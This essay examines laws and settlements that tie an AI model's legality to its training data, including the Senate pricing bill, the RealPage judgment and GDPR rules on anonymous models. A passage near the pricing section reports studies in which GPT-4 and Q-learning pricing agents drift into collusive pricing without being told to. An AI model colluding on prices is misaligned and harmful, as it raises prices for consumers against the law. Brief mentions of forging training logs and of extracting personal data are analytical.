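# Laws that make an AI model's legality depend on its training data, and whether compliance can be verified

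## Laws that look at what a model learned from

Most legal rules about artificial intelligence concern what a model does, such as whether it discriminates, defames someone or helps with a crime, but a smaller group of laws, court orders and bills concerns what went into the model. These rules can make it unlawful to use, sell or keep a model because its developer built it from rivals' private prices, personal data the developer had no right to process, copyrighted books or the outputs of another company's model, or built it on chips under export control. *Training data* is the material from which a developer computes a model, at any stage. *Training inputs* also include chips, computation and other models. An *input condition* is a rule that makes a model's lawfulness depend on its training inputs rather than its behaviour.

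The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced, would prohibit anyone from using or distributing a pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". Suppose two landlords set rents with software, one with a program trained on the landlord's own leases and the other with a program trained on competitors' confidential leases. Even if both programs recommended the same rent for every flat in the city, the bill would allow the first program and prohibit the second. PolicySoup's *S. 232 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *California Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (2025), describes a state bill that would apply under nearly the same condition.

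A court cannot distinguish the two programs by their recommendations. Inspecting their internals may not help either, because of what training does to data.

### From data to weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how training sets the weights. They start out random, so the outputs are meaningless. The training software runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast number of examples. For a language model, the expected output is the next word, or piece of a word, in the text. Once training ends, the model will still work if the developer discards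 every example.

Programs trained on different data can end up with the same weights. Suppose the rent program is the formula rent = a × area + b, where a and b are the weights. One landlord fits it to their own leases, a flat of 50 square metres let at $1,500 and one of 80 at $2,100, which give a = 600/30 = 20 and b = 500. Another fits it to rivals' leases, 60 square metres at $1,700 and 100 at $2,500, which give a = 800/40 = 20 and b = 500. Both programs price a 70-square-metre flat at $1,900, and an expert who inspects their weights can't tell which one was trained on rivals' leases.

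Real models have billions of weights, so two models trained on different data would not end up with the same weights by luck. But Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a developer might arrange something close to this. Each training step depends on an average over a small batch of examples, so a different batch can produce almost the same step. A developer could therefore replace the forbidden examples in the training log with permitted ones and present a history that leads to the same weights. Thudi and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a given item played no part in training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) disputes how usable the trick is, because the substitute batches do not reproduce the original steps closely enough and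 a checker can easily spot the mismatch. This is a serious practical objection, but it does little to help someone who has only the weights, since the checker needs a record of the training steps to compare.

A model sometimes retains a document it was trained on. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines *memorisation* for lawyers: a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Extraction* is deliberately getting the model to output such a copy. Memorisation happens during training, and the memorised data stays in the model whether or not anyone prompts for it. In the paper's example, researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion and got back a slightly grainy version of a photograph from its training set.

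How much a model memorises varies widely with its size, with duplicates in the data and with how strictly one defines a copy. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a finding that the language model GPT-J 6B had memorised at least 1% of a collection of more than 200 million documents. Extracting a document from a model can therefore be strong evidence that it was in the training data, but a failed attempt proves little. The rent formula, for example, has memorised nothing. No one could recover the leases from 20 and 500, even though the rival leases determined both numbers.

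Training also usually happens in stages. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own products. Anyone who does this starts with weights that came from training on someone else's data. The *provenance* of the training data, meaning where it came from, how the developer obtained it and on what terms, therefore has to cover every earlier stage as well as the last.

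*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, adds another step between the original data and the final model. A third landlord could use the rival-lease program to price a thousand imaginary flats, fit a new formula to the results, and arrive at 20 and 500 without seeing a lease. It is unclear whether the Senate bill would cover that landlord. Its definition includes nonpublic data "derived from" a competitor, which supports the government's case, but the landlord could rely on the exclusion for information passed on in a way that reveals no underlying competitor data.

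### Inputs, outputs, capability and disclosure

An *output rule* applies to what a system produces, so it would treat the two landlords the same. Google has defended that approach in a policy paper, arguing that conduct illegal without AI is already illegal with it. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* contrasts this argument with the growing number of input rules in California and the European Union. The objection to input rules has some merit, since if the rents are identical, it is fair to ask what harm was done by the program that learned from rivals' leases. The answer lies in the Senate bill's stated purpose, which is to target algorithms that *can* facilitate collusion, so the bill stops competitors' secrets from being shared without requiring proof that a particular rent was too high.

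A *capability rule* depends on how powerful a model is. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Computation is a training input, but the Act uses it as a proxy for ability. Whether the developer obtained the training data lawfully does not affect the count.

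Under a *disclosure rule*, the developer or user must tell someone what the inputs were. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. PYMNTS reports that in early filings under California's disclosure statute, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that their training data may include copyrighted material. A company can satisfy a disclosure rule by making an unflattering admission that may lose it the case under an input condition. The Senate bill contains both kinds of rule. Besides the ban, it would let the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission demand a report on a pricing algorithm within 30 days. The report would have to describe the data used to train the algorithm, and a senior officer would have to certify it under penalty of perjury.

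Engineers tend to treat a legal condition on a model's training data as if it were a rule about its outputs. In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) use the term "output equivalence" for the underlying assumption that a repaired model must be compliant if it behaves exactly like one that never saw the disputed data. They argue that even if the repaired model gave every possible output the same probability as a model retrained from scratch without the data, liability would remain because the unlawful copying has already happened. This argument assumes that unauthorised training on copyrighted work is infringement, which is contested. Two federal judges in California held in 2025 that training on books was fair use. Where the acquisition or the training was unlawful, the argument is hard to fault with respect to that past act. How far it also applies to the existing model depends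 on what the rule is aimed at.

### The act of training, the finished model and the later user

An input condition can have three targets. It may forbid *the act of training*, in which case the wrong is complete when the copying or processing occurs, and when and where that happens matters. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in England. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Getty's main claim about training largely fell away for lack of proof that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

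A rule may instead target *the finished model*, by barring a company from keeping the weights or requiring it to alter them. In copyright law, this depends partly on whether the weights are legally a copy of the works the model was trained on. A German and an English court have disagreed on this point, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026).

Finally, a law can target anyone who later uses or sells the model, as the Senate bill does. A landlord who subscribed to a program trained on rivals' leases would breach the bill's ban, but the firm that trained the program would not unless it also used or sold it.

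European data-protection law can treat a model's unlawful training separately from its later use. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered models built from unlawfully processed personal data. If a model still contains personal data and a different company deploys it, regulators should consider whether that company appropriately checked that the developer had not built the model unlawfully. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the original processing remains unlawful but should not affect the model's later operation. Utsunomiya and colleagues reject a similar cure for copyright.

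Later users often have difficulty checking what a model was trained on. Cooper and Grimmelmann divide the production of a generative model into eight stages, from the creation of the original works to the model's alignment with its developer's policies, and a different organisation can carry out each one. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes "license laundering", in which a dataset or model with no established rights acquires a definite licence further down the supply chain. For example, models trained on Books3, a collection of full-length books gathered without permission, were released under terms that replaced the dataset's own label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 93.4% of the model repositories it audited had no licence file. A rule aimed at users therefore places the duty on people who may have little information beyond a label.

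### Which facts about the data matter

The Senate bill's ban depends on where a piece of data came from and whether it was public. *Nonpublic competitor data* is commercial information about a rival that the general public cannot readily obtain, though each law defines it differently. Under this bill, the data must come from a competitor in the same or a related market, and it counts even if anonymised. Whether data comes from a competitor depends on who is using it. If all the rival leases had belonged to one competing landlord, that landlord could apparently run the same program lawfully, because the data would be its own.

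Other rules depend on how the developer obtained the data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), one of the two California cases, the judge found training on lawfully acquired books to be fair use but declined to rule for the company on the claims over pirated copies, so the legal effect of using a text could depend on where the copy came from. The data's age can also matter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) lets RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, train on rivals' nonpublic data if it is at least 12 months old and not from active leases. Rules may also depend on consent and licence terms, since a dataset may be open to academics but closed to commercial developers. Others may concern the chips used for training or the model whose outputs served as training data.

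Proving that a document was used in training is therefore rarely enough to show whether the law was followed. Even a perfect test for whether a certain lease was in the training data would not show how old the lease was when the model was trained, who supplied it or whether the owner had agreed.

### Rule, burden, evidence, remedy

A judge deciding a case about a model's training data has to start with the legal rule, because the rule determines which property of which input is in dispute, at which stage of training, and whose conduct matters.

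If the only evidence is the pair of numbers 20 and 500, whichever side has the burden of proving whether the model was trained on rival leases will lose, be it the government or the landlord. Legislators can shift this burden with a *rebuttable presumption*, a fact that the court takes as true until the other side disproves it. The Senate bill includes a presumption that users of a shared algorithm have an unlawful agreement, but the plaintiff must still show that the algorithm falls under the ban.

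Training records are the most direct evidence of what a model learned from, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that a developer can show an inspector a clean dataset and have trained on another. *Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. A *planted marker*, or canary, is a random string or pattern that an owner puts into data before release to detect its use later. *Data attribution* estimates how much particular items changed a model's behaviour. Investigators may also try to extract training data from the model, or look for signs that it was distilled from another model.

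Two rates describe the accuracy of any test that sorts items into "used" and "not used". The *true positive rate* is the share of used items that the test correctly reports as used. The *false positive rate* is the share of unused items that it wrongly reports as used. If a test with rates of 80% and 5% is run on 1,000 documents that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not, it flags 800 of the former and 50 of the latter, so about 94% of the flagged documents were used. If the same test is run on 100 used documents and 10,000 unused ones, it flags 80 and 500, so only about 14% of the flagged documents were used. A court would be wrong to take a 5% false positive rate to mean a 95% chance that a flagged document was used, and very wrong in the second case, because that chance also depends on how many of the tested documents were used.

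Under the Senate bill, the remedy could be an injunction, together with a civil penalty of at least $10,000 for each day of violation or the total price of everything sold with the algorithm's help. Elsewhere it may be a *model deletion order*, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to destroy a model because of how it obtained the training data. A company will usually prefer *unlearning*, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. The landlord who trained on rivals' leases would find it hard to show that unlearning had worked. If the landlord's own leases lie on the same line, retraining on those alone produces 20 and 500 again.

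## Pricing software trained on competitors' private data

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main U.S. antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff in a price-fixing case normally must prove that competitors agreed. An agreement is hard to prove when rival landlords never speak to each other and just subscribe to the same software. Legislators and prosecutors have responded by regulating the data that goes into the software, and some of their rules cover training as well as day-to-day use.

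### The federal bill

Under the U.S. Senate bill's ban, a landlord could not lawfully use a model trained in 2019 on rivals' confidential leases, even if the developer had since deleted every lease. The bill sets no minimum amount of data and no age at which data stops counting. It defines a pricing algorithm as any computational process that recommends or sets a price, including a wage, or a commercial term, such as a discount or the quantity on offer. The bill excludes information that reveals no underlying competitor data, such as news reports and generalised survey results.

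A person can violate the ban without an agreement, without a second user, and without knowing how the developer trained the model. Those matters are relevant only to the presumption of agreement. To invoke the presumption against a landlord, a plaintiff must show that the algorithm would violate the ban, that the landlord used it to set prices, and that someone else used it to set prices in the same or a related market. Against a developer, the plaintiff need only show that two or more customers used the algorithm in this way, or that the developer distributed it to two or more customers intending them to do so.

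Only a defendant that neither developed nor distributed the algorithm can rebut the presumption. It must show by clear and convincing evidence that it did not know, or could not reasonably have known, that the algorithm "used nonpublic competitor data". The drafting is loose because the clause on distributors' liability mentions training separately, but the rebuttal clause does not. A landlord who knew only about the training might therefore argue that the defence is still open.

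The two measures of the civil penalty can give very different sums. For a landlord who uses the algorithm to price 400 flats at $2,000 a month, the minimum daily penalty adds up to $300,000 over 30 days, while the total price of everything sold with the algorithm in that time is $800,000. The bill joins the two measures with "or" and does not specify who chooses between them.

The government could demand a report in which the company would have to list the sources of its data and how often it collected the data. The company would also have to disclose any change to the algorithm between the request and the certification, which would make it harder to retrain the algorithm secretly during that period.

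### California and New York

California's legislature considered two bills on the subject in 2025. SB 295, which failed, had a training condition close to the federal one. AB 325 began with a similar condition, but legislators removed it before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that October.

As enacted, AB 325 covers "common pricing algorithms", defined as methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitor data to influence a price. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. The data need not be private. The statute doesn't mention training, but a plaintiff could argue that a model trained on competitor data "uses" that data.

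New York's 2025 law on rent-setting software applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Such software collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners, analyses them and recommends terms. Training an algorithm on this information counts as analysis, and the law covers public information too. RealPage, the rent-software company, challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by restricting speech based on lawful information.

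The federal bill and the New York law both refer to training, but only the New York law is in force. In California, the defense of a pricing model would mostly concern agreement and coercion, and the training data would be evidence on those points.

### What the RealPage judgment requires

The most detailed restriction on the data pricing software may use comes from a settlement. The U.S. government sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to competing landlords. The complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), alleges under a separate heading that training relied on sensitive data to generate "learned parameters" (weights).

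A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the approval on 18 May, and Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported it the next day. The summary under MLex's headline calls the approval preliminary, but the headline calls it final, and WSOC-TV, a Charlotte station, also reports that the judge approved a final judgment. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The terms below come from the proposed judgment that the U.S. Department of Justice filed in November 2025.

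The judgment distinguishes *runtime operation*, when the software produces a rent recommendation, from *model training*, when data is analysed to create or adjust a model. If the rent formula is 20 × area + 500, applying it to a flat is runtime operation, and working out the 20 and the 500 is training.

At runtime, RealPage generally may not use nonpublic data from properties with other owners. It may do so for a building with less than two years of its own records, but only if the building's owner has no comparable building and the data comes from outside the building's metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data it collected before the end of September 2024.

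Training on other owners' nonpublic data is subject to looser limits, mainly that the data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. Whether a lease is active depends on the end date that the property's manager or owner entered. But leases in a database backup made at least 16 months before RealPage puts the model into service do not count as active, whatever their end dates. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) justifies this exception with federal statistics showing that 12 months is the most common lease length and only about 7% of leases run longer. A backup that old should therefore contain virtually no active leases.

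A further clause restricts what data each of the three models in AI Revenue Management, RealPage's main product, may train on. AI Demand predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat. AI Supply I and AI Supply II both predict whether a current tenant will renew. AI Supply I makes its prediction before the landlord has approved a new rent, and AI Supply II makes its prediction afterwards. Only AI Supply II may train on other owners' rents, because it has to predict how tenants respond to a renewal offer.

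The judgment also lets the three existing models learn differences between states but not between smaller areas, and it bars any future model trained on other owners' nonpublic data from learning geographic differences within the country. The Department of Justice reasoned that harm to a local market is unlikely because states tend to be larger than the largest local market in its complaint. This is probably right for Texas but less convincing for Rhode Island, which lies entirely inside the Providence metropolitan area, so a state variable is in effect a variable for part of one city's market.

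RealPage had 180 days to retrain its models on data that meets these conditions. The period began when the court entered an earlier stipulation, which was filed with the proposed judgment on 24 November 2025, so it cannot have ended before 23 May 2026. The clause restricts the data "used to train all models", which suggests that RealPage cannot just fine-tune the old weights on permitted leases, since the resulting model would still have been trained partly on forbidden ones. But no clause orders RealPage to destroy the old weights. Checking whether retraining removed the old data's influence is a separate technical problem.

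### One lease file, record by record

Suppose RealPage starts using a retrained model on 1 June 2026 and draws on a file of other owners' records. The judgment does not specify when the 12 months start and end, so the table is based on the assumption that they run from the day the lease is signed to the day the model enters service.

| Record | May it enter training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lease signed 1 March 2025, ended 28 February 2026 | Yes | 15 months old and expired; the rent may train only AI Supply II |
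| Lease signed 1 August 2025, ended 31 January 2026 | No | Expired, but only 10 months old |
| Lease signed 1 March 2025, ends 31 August 2026 | No | Old enough, but still active |
| Lease signed 2 January 2025, ends 31 December 2026, from a backup dated 15 January 2025 | Yes | The backup is more than 16 months old, so the lease does not count as active |
| A rival's confidential rent from 2022, typed in by a landlord who uses the software | No | The exception for old data does not cover data that users enter about rivals |
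| Asking rent on a public website last week | Yes | Public data |

The test is formal. The fourth lease is permitted because of the age of the backup, even though the tenant still lives in the flat and pays that rent. The third record would also pass if a manager had mistakenly entered 31 August 2025 as the lease's end date, because the definition relies on the date entered.

To show a breach, an investigator would want the training file or the query that produced it, along with the lease database and the date the model went into service. High rents in Charlotte would not prove a breach, but a single lease from August 2025 in the file would, as would a rent column among the inputs to AI Demand or a postcode among the inputs to any of the three models. If a model's weights had not changed since before the deadline, RealPage had not retrained it, though this is a breach only if the old training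 data failed the conditions.

### Who checks, and who signs

The judgment provides for a monitor whom the government selects, the court approves and RealPage pays. The monitor serves for three years, and the government can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor may inspect the software's code and a plain-language description of its steps, obtain documents showing how RealPage trains the models and whether it uses nonpublic data, and interview staff. RealPage must also give "full and complete access" to its books and records, and the government may also copy data itself.

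These are broad powers, and they should reach the training file, though they cannot rule out a substituted dataset.

RealPage's general counsel must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has complied with the data restrictions. For training, the antitrust compliance officer certifies only that the company has taken "reasonable steps" to comply with the rule on the age of data. The officer could therefore sign honestly even if a forbidden lease was accidentally included in the training data, while the general counsel could not safely sign after learning of it.

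If the government later accuses RealPage of contempt, it needs to prove only that a violation more likely than not occurred. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

Separate settlements with landlords who use such software set stricter limits on training. The Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), a settlement between nine states and the apartment company LivCor, bars LivCor from training its own pricing models on outside companies' nonpublic data, however old the data is. LivCor may pool nonpublic data from properties it manages for different owners, provided the data leaves out rents, discounts and occupancy. It generally may not use a vendor's product that was trained on other owners' nonpublic data. A large exception lets LivCor use any product that complies with the RealPage judgment, which allows RealPage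 to train its models on data that LivCor may not use to train its own.

Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 flats, accepted similar limits in July 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), if the company uses an outside product, it must either obtain the vendor's certification, which covers training data, or accept a monitor. Relying on the vendor is sensible because the vendor, not the landlord, has the records, but it means the landlord's proof of compliance is largely the vendor's certification.

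The RealPage judgment expressly preserves the power of states and cities to impose further requirements on nonpublic data. Neither New York's law nor the Senate bill has an exception for data that is 12 months old, so a model that satisfies the judgment could still be unlawful under either. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states asking the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement had made their own claims moot.

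### Gaps in the judgment

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, found the judgment's central term ambiguous. The runtime ban covers data from "unaffiliated" properties, which are those whose owners differ from the owner of a "subject property". A subject property is one for which the software recommends prices. If that means only the building currently being priced, every competitor's building is unaffiliated. But if it means every building that uses the software, only buildings whose landlords aren't RealPage customers are unaffiliated, and RealPage could keep pooling its customers' data.

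The training rule uses the same term, so the second reading would also exclude most of the data that matters from that rule. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading. Under the judgment, courts must interpret its provisions in light of its competitive purpose, even when they are ambiguous, and the government says that under the runtime ban, recommendations will rest on an owner's own nonpublic data or on public data. Still, the ambiguity was avoidable, and it matters because enforcement depends on sorting records into permitted and forbidden.

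The institute also objected that landlords can enter confidential information about their rivals and have RealPage use it. This is a real gap at runtime, since a landlord in a concentrated market could collect competitors' plans and type them in. But the training clause forbids RealPage from training on such data, contrary to the institute's claim. The Department of Justice's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) answered eight comments on the settlement and stood by the proposed terms.

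### Whether training data is the right target

RealPage denies that the data did any harm. Its lawyer argued, in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* (2025), that aggregated and anonymised nonpublic data had led to lower rents, because tenants typically pay less than the advertised rent. The mechanism is plausible. If a flat is advertised at $2,000 a month with one month free, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month over the year, so a model that uses only advertised rents will overestimate what tenants are willing to pay. But a landlord who knows what tenants pay next door can also avoid cutting rent more than is needed to compete, and the lawyer's statement does not show which effect is larger.

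A different objection is that pricing programs can reach high prices without any private data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello simulated a market in which each firm set prices with its own Q-learning program, simple software that learns by trial and error which prices earn the most in each situation. The programs saw the previous round's prices and their own profits, and could not communicate. In the basic two-firm market, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

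The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both gradually returned to the high price over the following rounds. This response resembles the punishment that holds a human cartel together, which makes the high prices harder to dismiss as a failure to learn. The main weakness is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice against each other, more than any landlord has.

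Language models seem to need much less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small differences in the instructions, such as whether they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, changed how high the prices went. A simulated market with two sellers differs greatly from a city's rental market, so the experiments show that this outcome is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is.

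The laws and the judgment described here would probably not cover these programs, since each firm runs its own and uses only public prices. The American Antitrust Institute argues that shared software could also raise rents without private data. For example, RealPage could recommend an arbitrary 20% increase to every customer in a city, and landlords who expected their rivals to receive the same advice could safely raise rents by 10%.

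A restriction on training data can also forbid too much. The Justice Department concluded that year-old data from expired leases raises little concern in this industry, but under the Senate bill a single ten-year-old lease in the training data would make a model unlawful. Averages can also be harmless if they are old enough and cover enough properties. The bill's exclusion for generalised survey results would protect some of them, although its definition of nonpublic data includes anonymised data.

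The best reply to these objections is that a rule about data is easier for companies to follow and for judges to enforce than a rule against collusive rents. A programmer can exclude every lease signed after a certain date with one line of code, and a court enforcing the RealPage judgment can check the date. To decide whether a rent is collusive, economists have to estimate what it would have been in a competitive market, and each side will hire economists who disagree. This advantage seems enough to justify a ban on using rivals' current data, even though the ban will miss some collusion. It is a weaker argument for banning old data too, because a rule that allows data past a certain age is nearly as easy to follow.

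Besides enforcing the input rule, the government can keep tracking rents in the affected cities, as the American Antitrust Institute recommended, and act on the results. For five years, it can reopen the case even if every record in the training file is lawful, and the court can order more relief if it finds a reasonable probability that the settlement did not fully redress the alleged violations.

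## Models trained on unlawfully processed personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to far more models than the pricing rules, because almost any large collection of text contains *personal data* (information relating to an identified or identifiable person). The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, needs a legal basis for training on it and must be able to show that it had one. A developer under investigation therefore has to justify its training, whereas under the U.S. Senate's pricing bill the plaintiff has to show what data the model was trained on.

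Developers can't easily ask millions of strangers for consent, so they often rely on another legal basis, *legitimate interest*, which has three conditions. The developer must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as building a chatbot to help its users. The processing must be necessary for that interest, with no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. For this third condition, regulators consider what those people could reasonably have expected, including whether they had any relationship with the company and whether they knew their data was online. A company training on its own users' public posts will find this condition easier to meet than one that scraped strangers' posts.

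A stricter rule covers health, religion and other *special categories* of data, which nobody may process without a specific exception. The EU's Court of Justice has held that when a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data in bulk and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Read literally, the ruling would apply to most scraping of the open web.

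### When a model counts as anonymous

The effect of unlawful training on a finished model depends mainly on whether the model still contains personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that regulators must assess this case by case. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice, is never anonymous. Any other model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both of somebody extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and of somebody obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

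The likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Suppose a developer trains a model on posts by a million people, and an easy attack reliably recovers the phone numbers of 50 of them. The average risk is 1 in 20,000, but the model is not anonymous, because the attack is almost certain to expose those 50 people's numbers.

Whether a model passes the test also depends on how people can access it. An output filter that blocks phone numbers helps against people who can only send queries, but not against someone who has the weights. The same model could pass the test on a company's internal server and fail it once anyone can download the weights.

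The board lists evidence that regulators may ask for, none of it decisive by itself:

- how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit any one person's influence on the model
- audits and code reviews confirming that the developer built the model as planned
- results of attacks on the model, including membership inference, attempts to make it repeat training text, and *model inversion*, which works back from a model's responses to its data
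- records of who ran the tests, when and how thoroughly, with the web addresses of the sources and the ratio of training data to weights

If a regulator can't confirm from this material that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. The regulator does not have to extract anything itself.

The legal question is whether information in the model relates to an identifiable person, but the only way to answer it is to attack the model and see what comes out. A failed attack helps the developer, and weak attacks fail more often than strong ones, so the developer has a reason to test badly. The board partly guards against this by treating a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. However, it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and the accuracy of the inference tests varies widely. The law firm Gibson Dunn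 (2024) called the bar high and warned that national regulators could apply the Opinion differently. This seems likely, given the lack of a numerical threshold.

### Hamburg's view that language models store no personal data

Five months before the Opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that no such test is necessary for language models because of how they process text. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, pieces that are usually shorter than a word, and converts each one into a number. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the weights so that "ller" is a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts and "he" in others, which gives *Mühe*, the German word for "effort". The authority concluded that the weights hold patterns of language and no information about Mia Müller. By contrast,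 IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court of Justice has treated as personal data, point to a particular person or their property.

The authority accepted that researchers have made models reproduce training text, but argued that a means of identification counts under the law only if it is legal and doesn't take disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise, as well as the training data to confirm that a result is genuine, and breaking through a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. One research team put the cost of its attack at $200. The authority replied that this covered only the 25 million queries and left out the skilled labour and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

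The argument from tokens would also exclude ordinary digital records from personal data. A hospital's computer stores Mia Müller's file as numbers that each stand for a letter. None of the numbers is about her, but the file is still personal data because the computer can turn them back into her diagnosis. The EDPB likewise held that information can relate to a person however it is encoded. Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority took a similar position, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. Hamburg's authority rejects the comparison with encrypted files because no key restores the training data in full. It is right about the key, but Mia Müller has a complaint if the model reproduces even one sentence about her.

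The argument from effort is better, since the EDPB's test also ignores attacks that nobody is reasonably likely to use. But the effort differs between models and falls as tools improve, so it is a reason to test each model rather than exempt them all. People can also sometimes check a result without the training data, for example by calling a phone number that a chatbot has produced. VISCHER (2024), a Swiss law firm, replied to Hamburg that the prompt is the means of identification, so whether anyone is likely to use it depends on the application. This seems right, because a tool that drafts letters inside a hospital will receive very different prompts from a public chatbot.

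### What unlawful training does to later use

Regulators can act against unlawful training whatever happens to the model afterwards. They may fine the developer, temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that is proportionate. Proportionality depends on the risk to people, how serious the breach is, how much data is involved and whether the remedy is feasible. A developer may be able to avoid deletion by retraining the model. U.S. regulators have also ordered companies to delete models.

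Whether *using* the model is lawful is a separate question. The Opinion addresses it only for training that lacked a legal basis and does not cover other breaches, such as failing to inform people.

If a developer uses its own model and the model still contains personal data, the use is not automatically unlawful. Regulators decide case by case whether training and use had separate purposes and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of the use. If the developer relies on legitimate interest for the use, regulators will count the unlawful training against it, for instance because people could not have expected the use. If a regulator orders the developer to erase the data, the developer can't keep processing it in the model.

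If another organisation deploys the model, it is responsible for its own processing. Its check on the model's origins should cover where the data came from, whether any of it leaked in a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check must be more thorough when the risk to the people in the training data is greater. The unlawful origin is also a factor in the deployer's balancing of interests, but it may carry less weight if there are filters that the deployer cannot circumvent. Regulators keep their powers over the developer, and if they order erasure, the developer may have to notify the deployer.

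If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it. The deployer still needs evidence of anonymity, because the board will not accept an unsupported claim. Regulators can also still act against the developer over the unlawful training. The Opinion refers to the full list of corrective measures, which includes erasing the model, but an order to erase a model that contains no personal data would be hard to defend as proportionate.

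### A hospital with an unlawfully trained model

Suppose a private hospital buys a language model to draft discharge letters and runs it on its own servers. Six months later, a regulator finds that the developer scraped a patients' forum without a legal basis.

The hospital should have asked about the data before it bought the model. If the model was part of a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the system came with a declaration from its provider that it complies with data protection law. A regulator may take this declaration into account, but it proves little because it is the provider's own statement. A careful check that found nothing would help the hospital defend its use of the model during the first six months, but not much afterwards, because the hospital can no longer claim ignorance.

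The hospital now needs to know whether the forum posts are still in the model. The developer randomly samples 10,000 of the forum's million posts and prompts the model with the opening words of each. In 12 cases (0.12%), the model continues with the writer's username and diagnosis. Even at this low rate, the hospital could not safely treat the model as anonymous, because the outputs are health data about 12 identifiable people and any employee with access to the model could repeat the test.

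Even if this attack recovered none of 10,000 randomly sampled posts, the usual 95% upper confidence limit would be about 3 in 10,000. The attack might therefore still recover up to 300 of the million posts, and a better attack might recover more.

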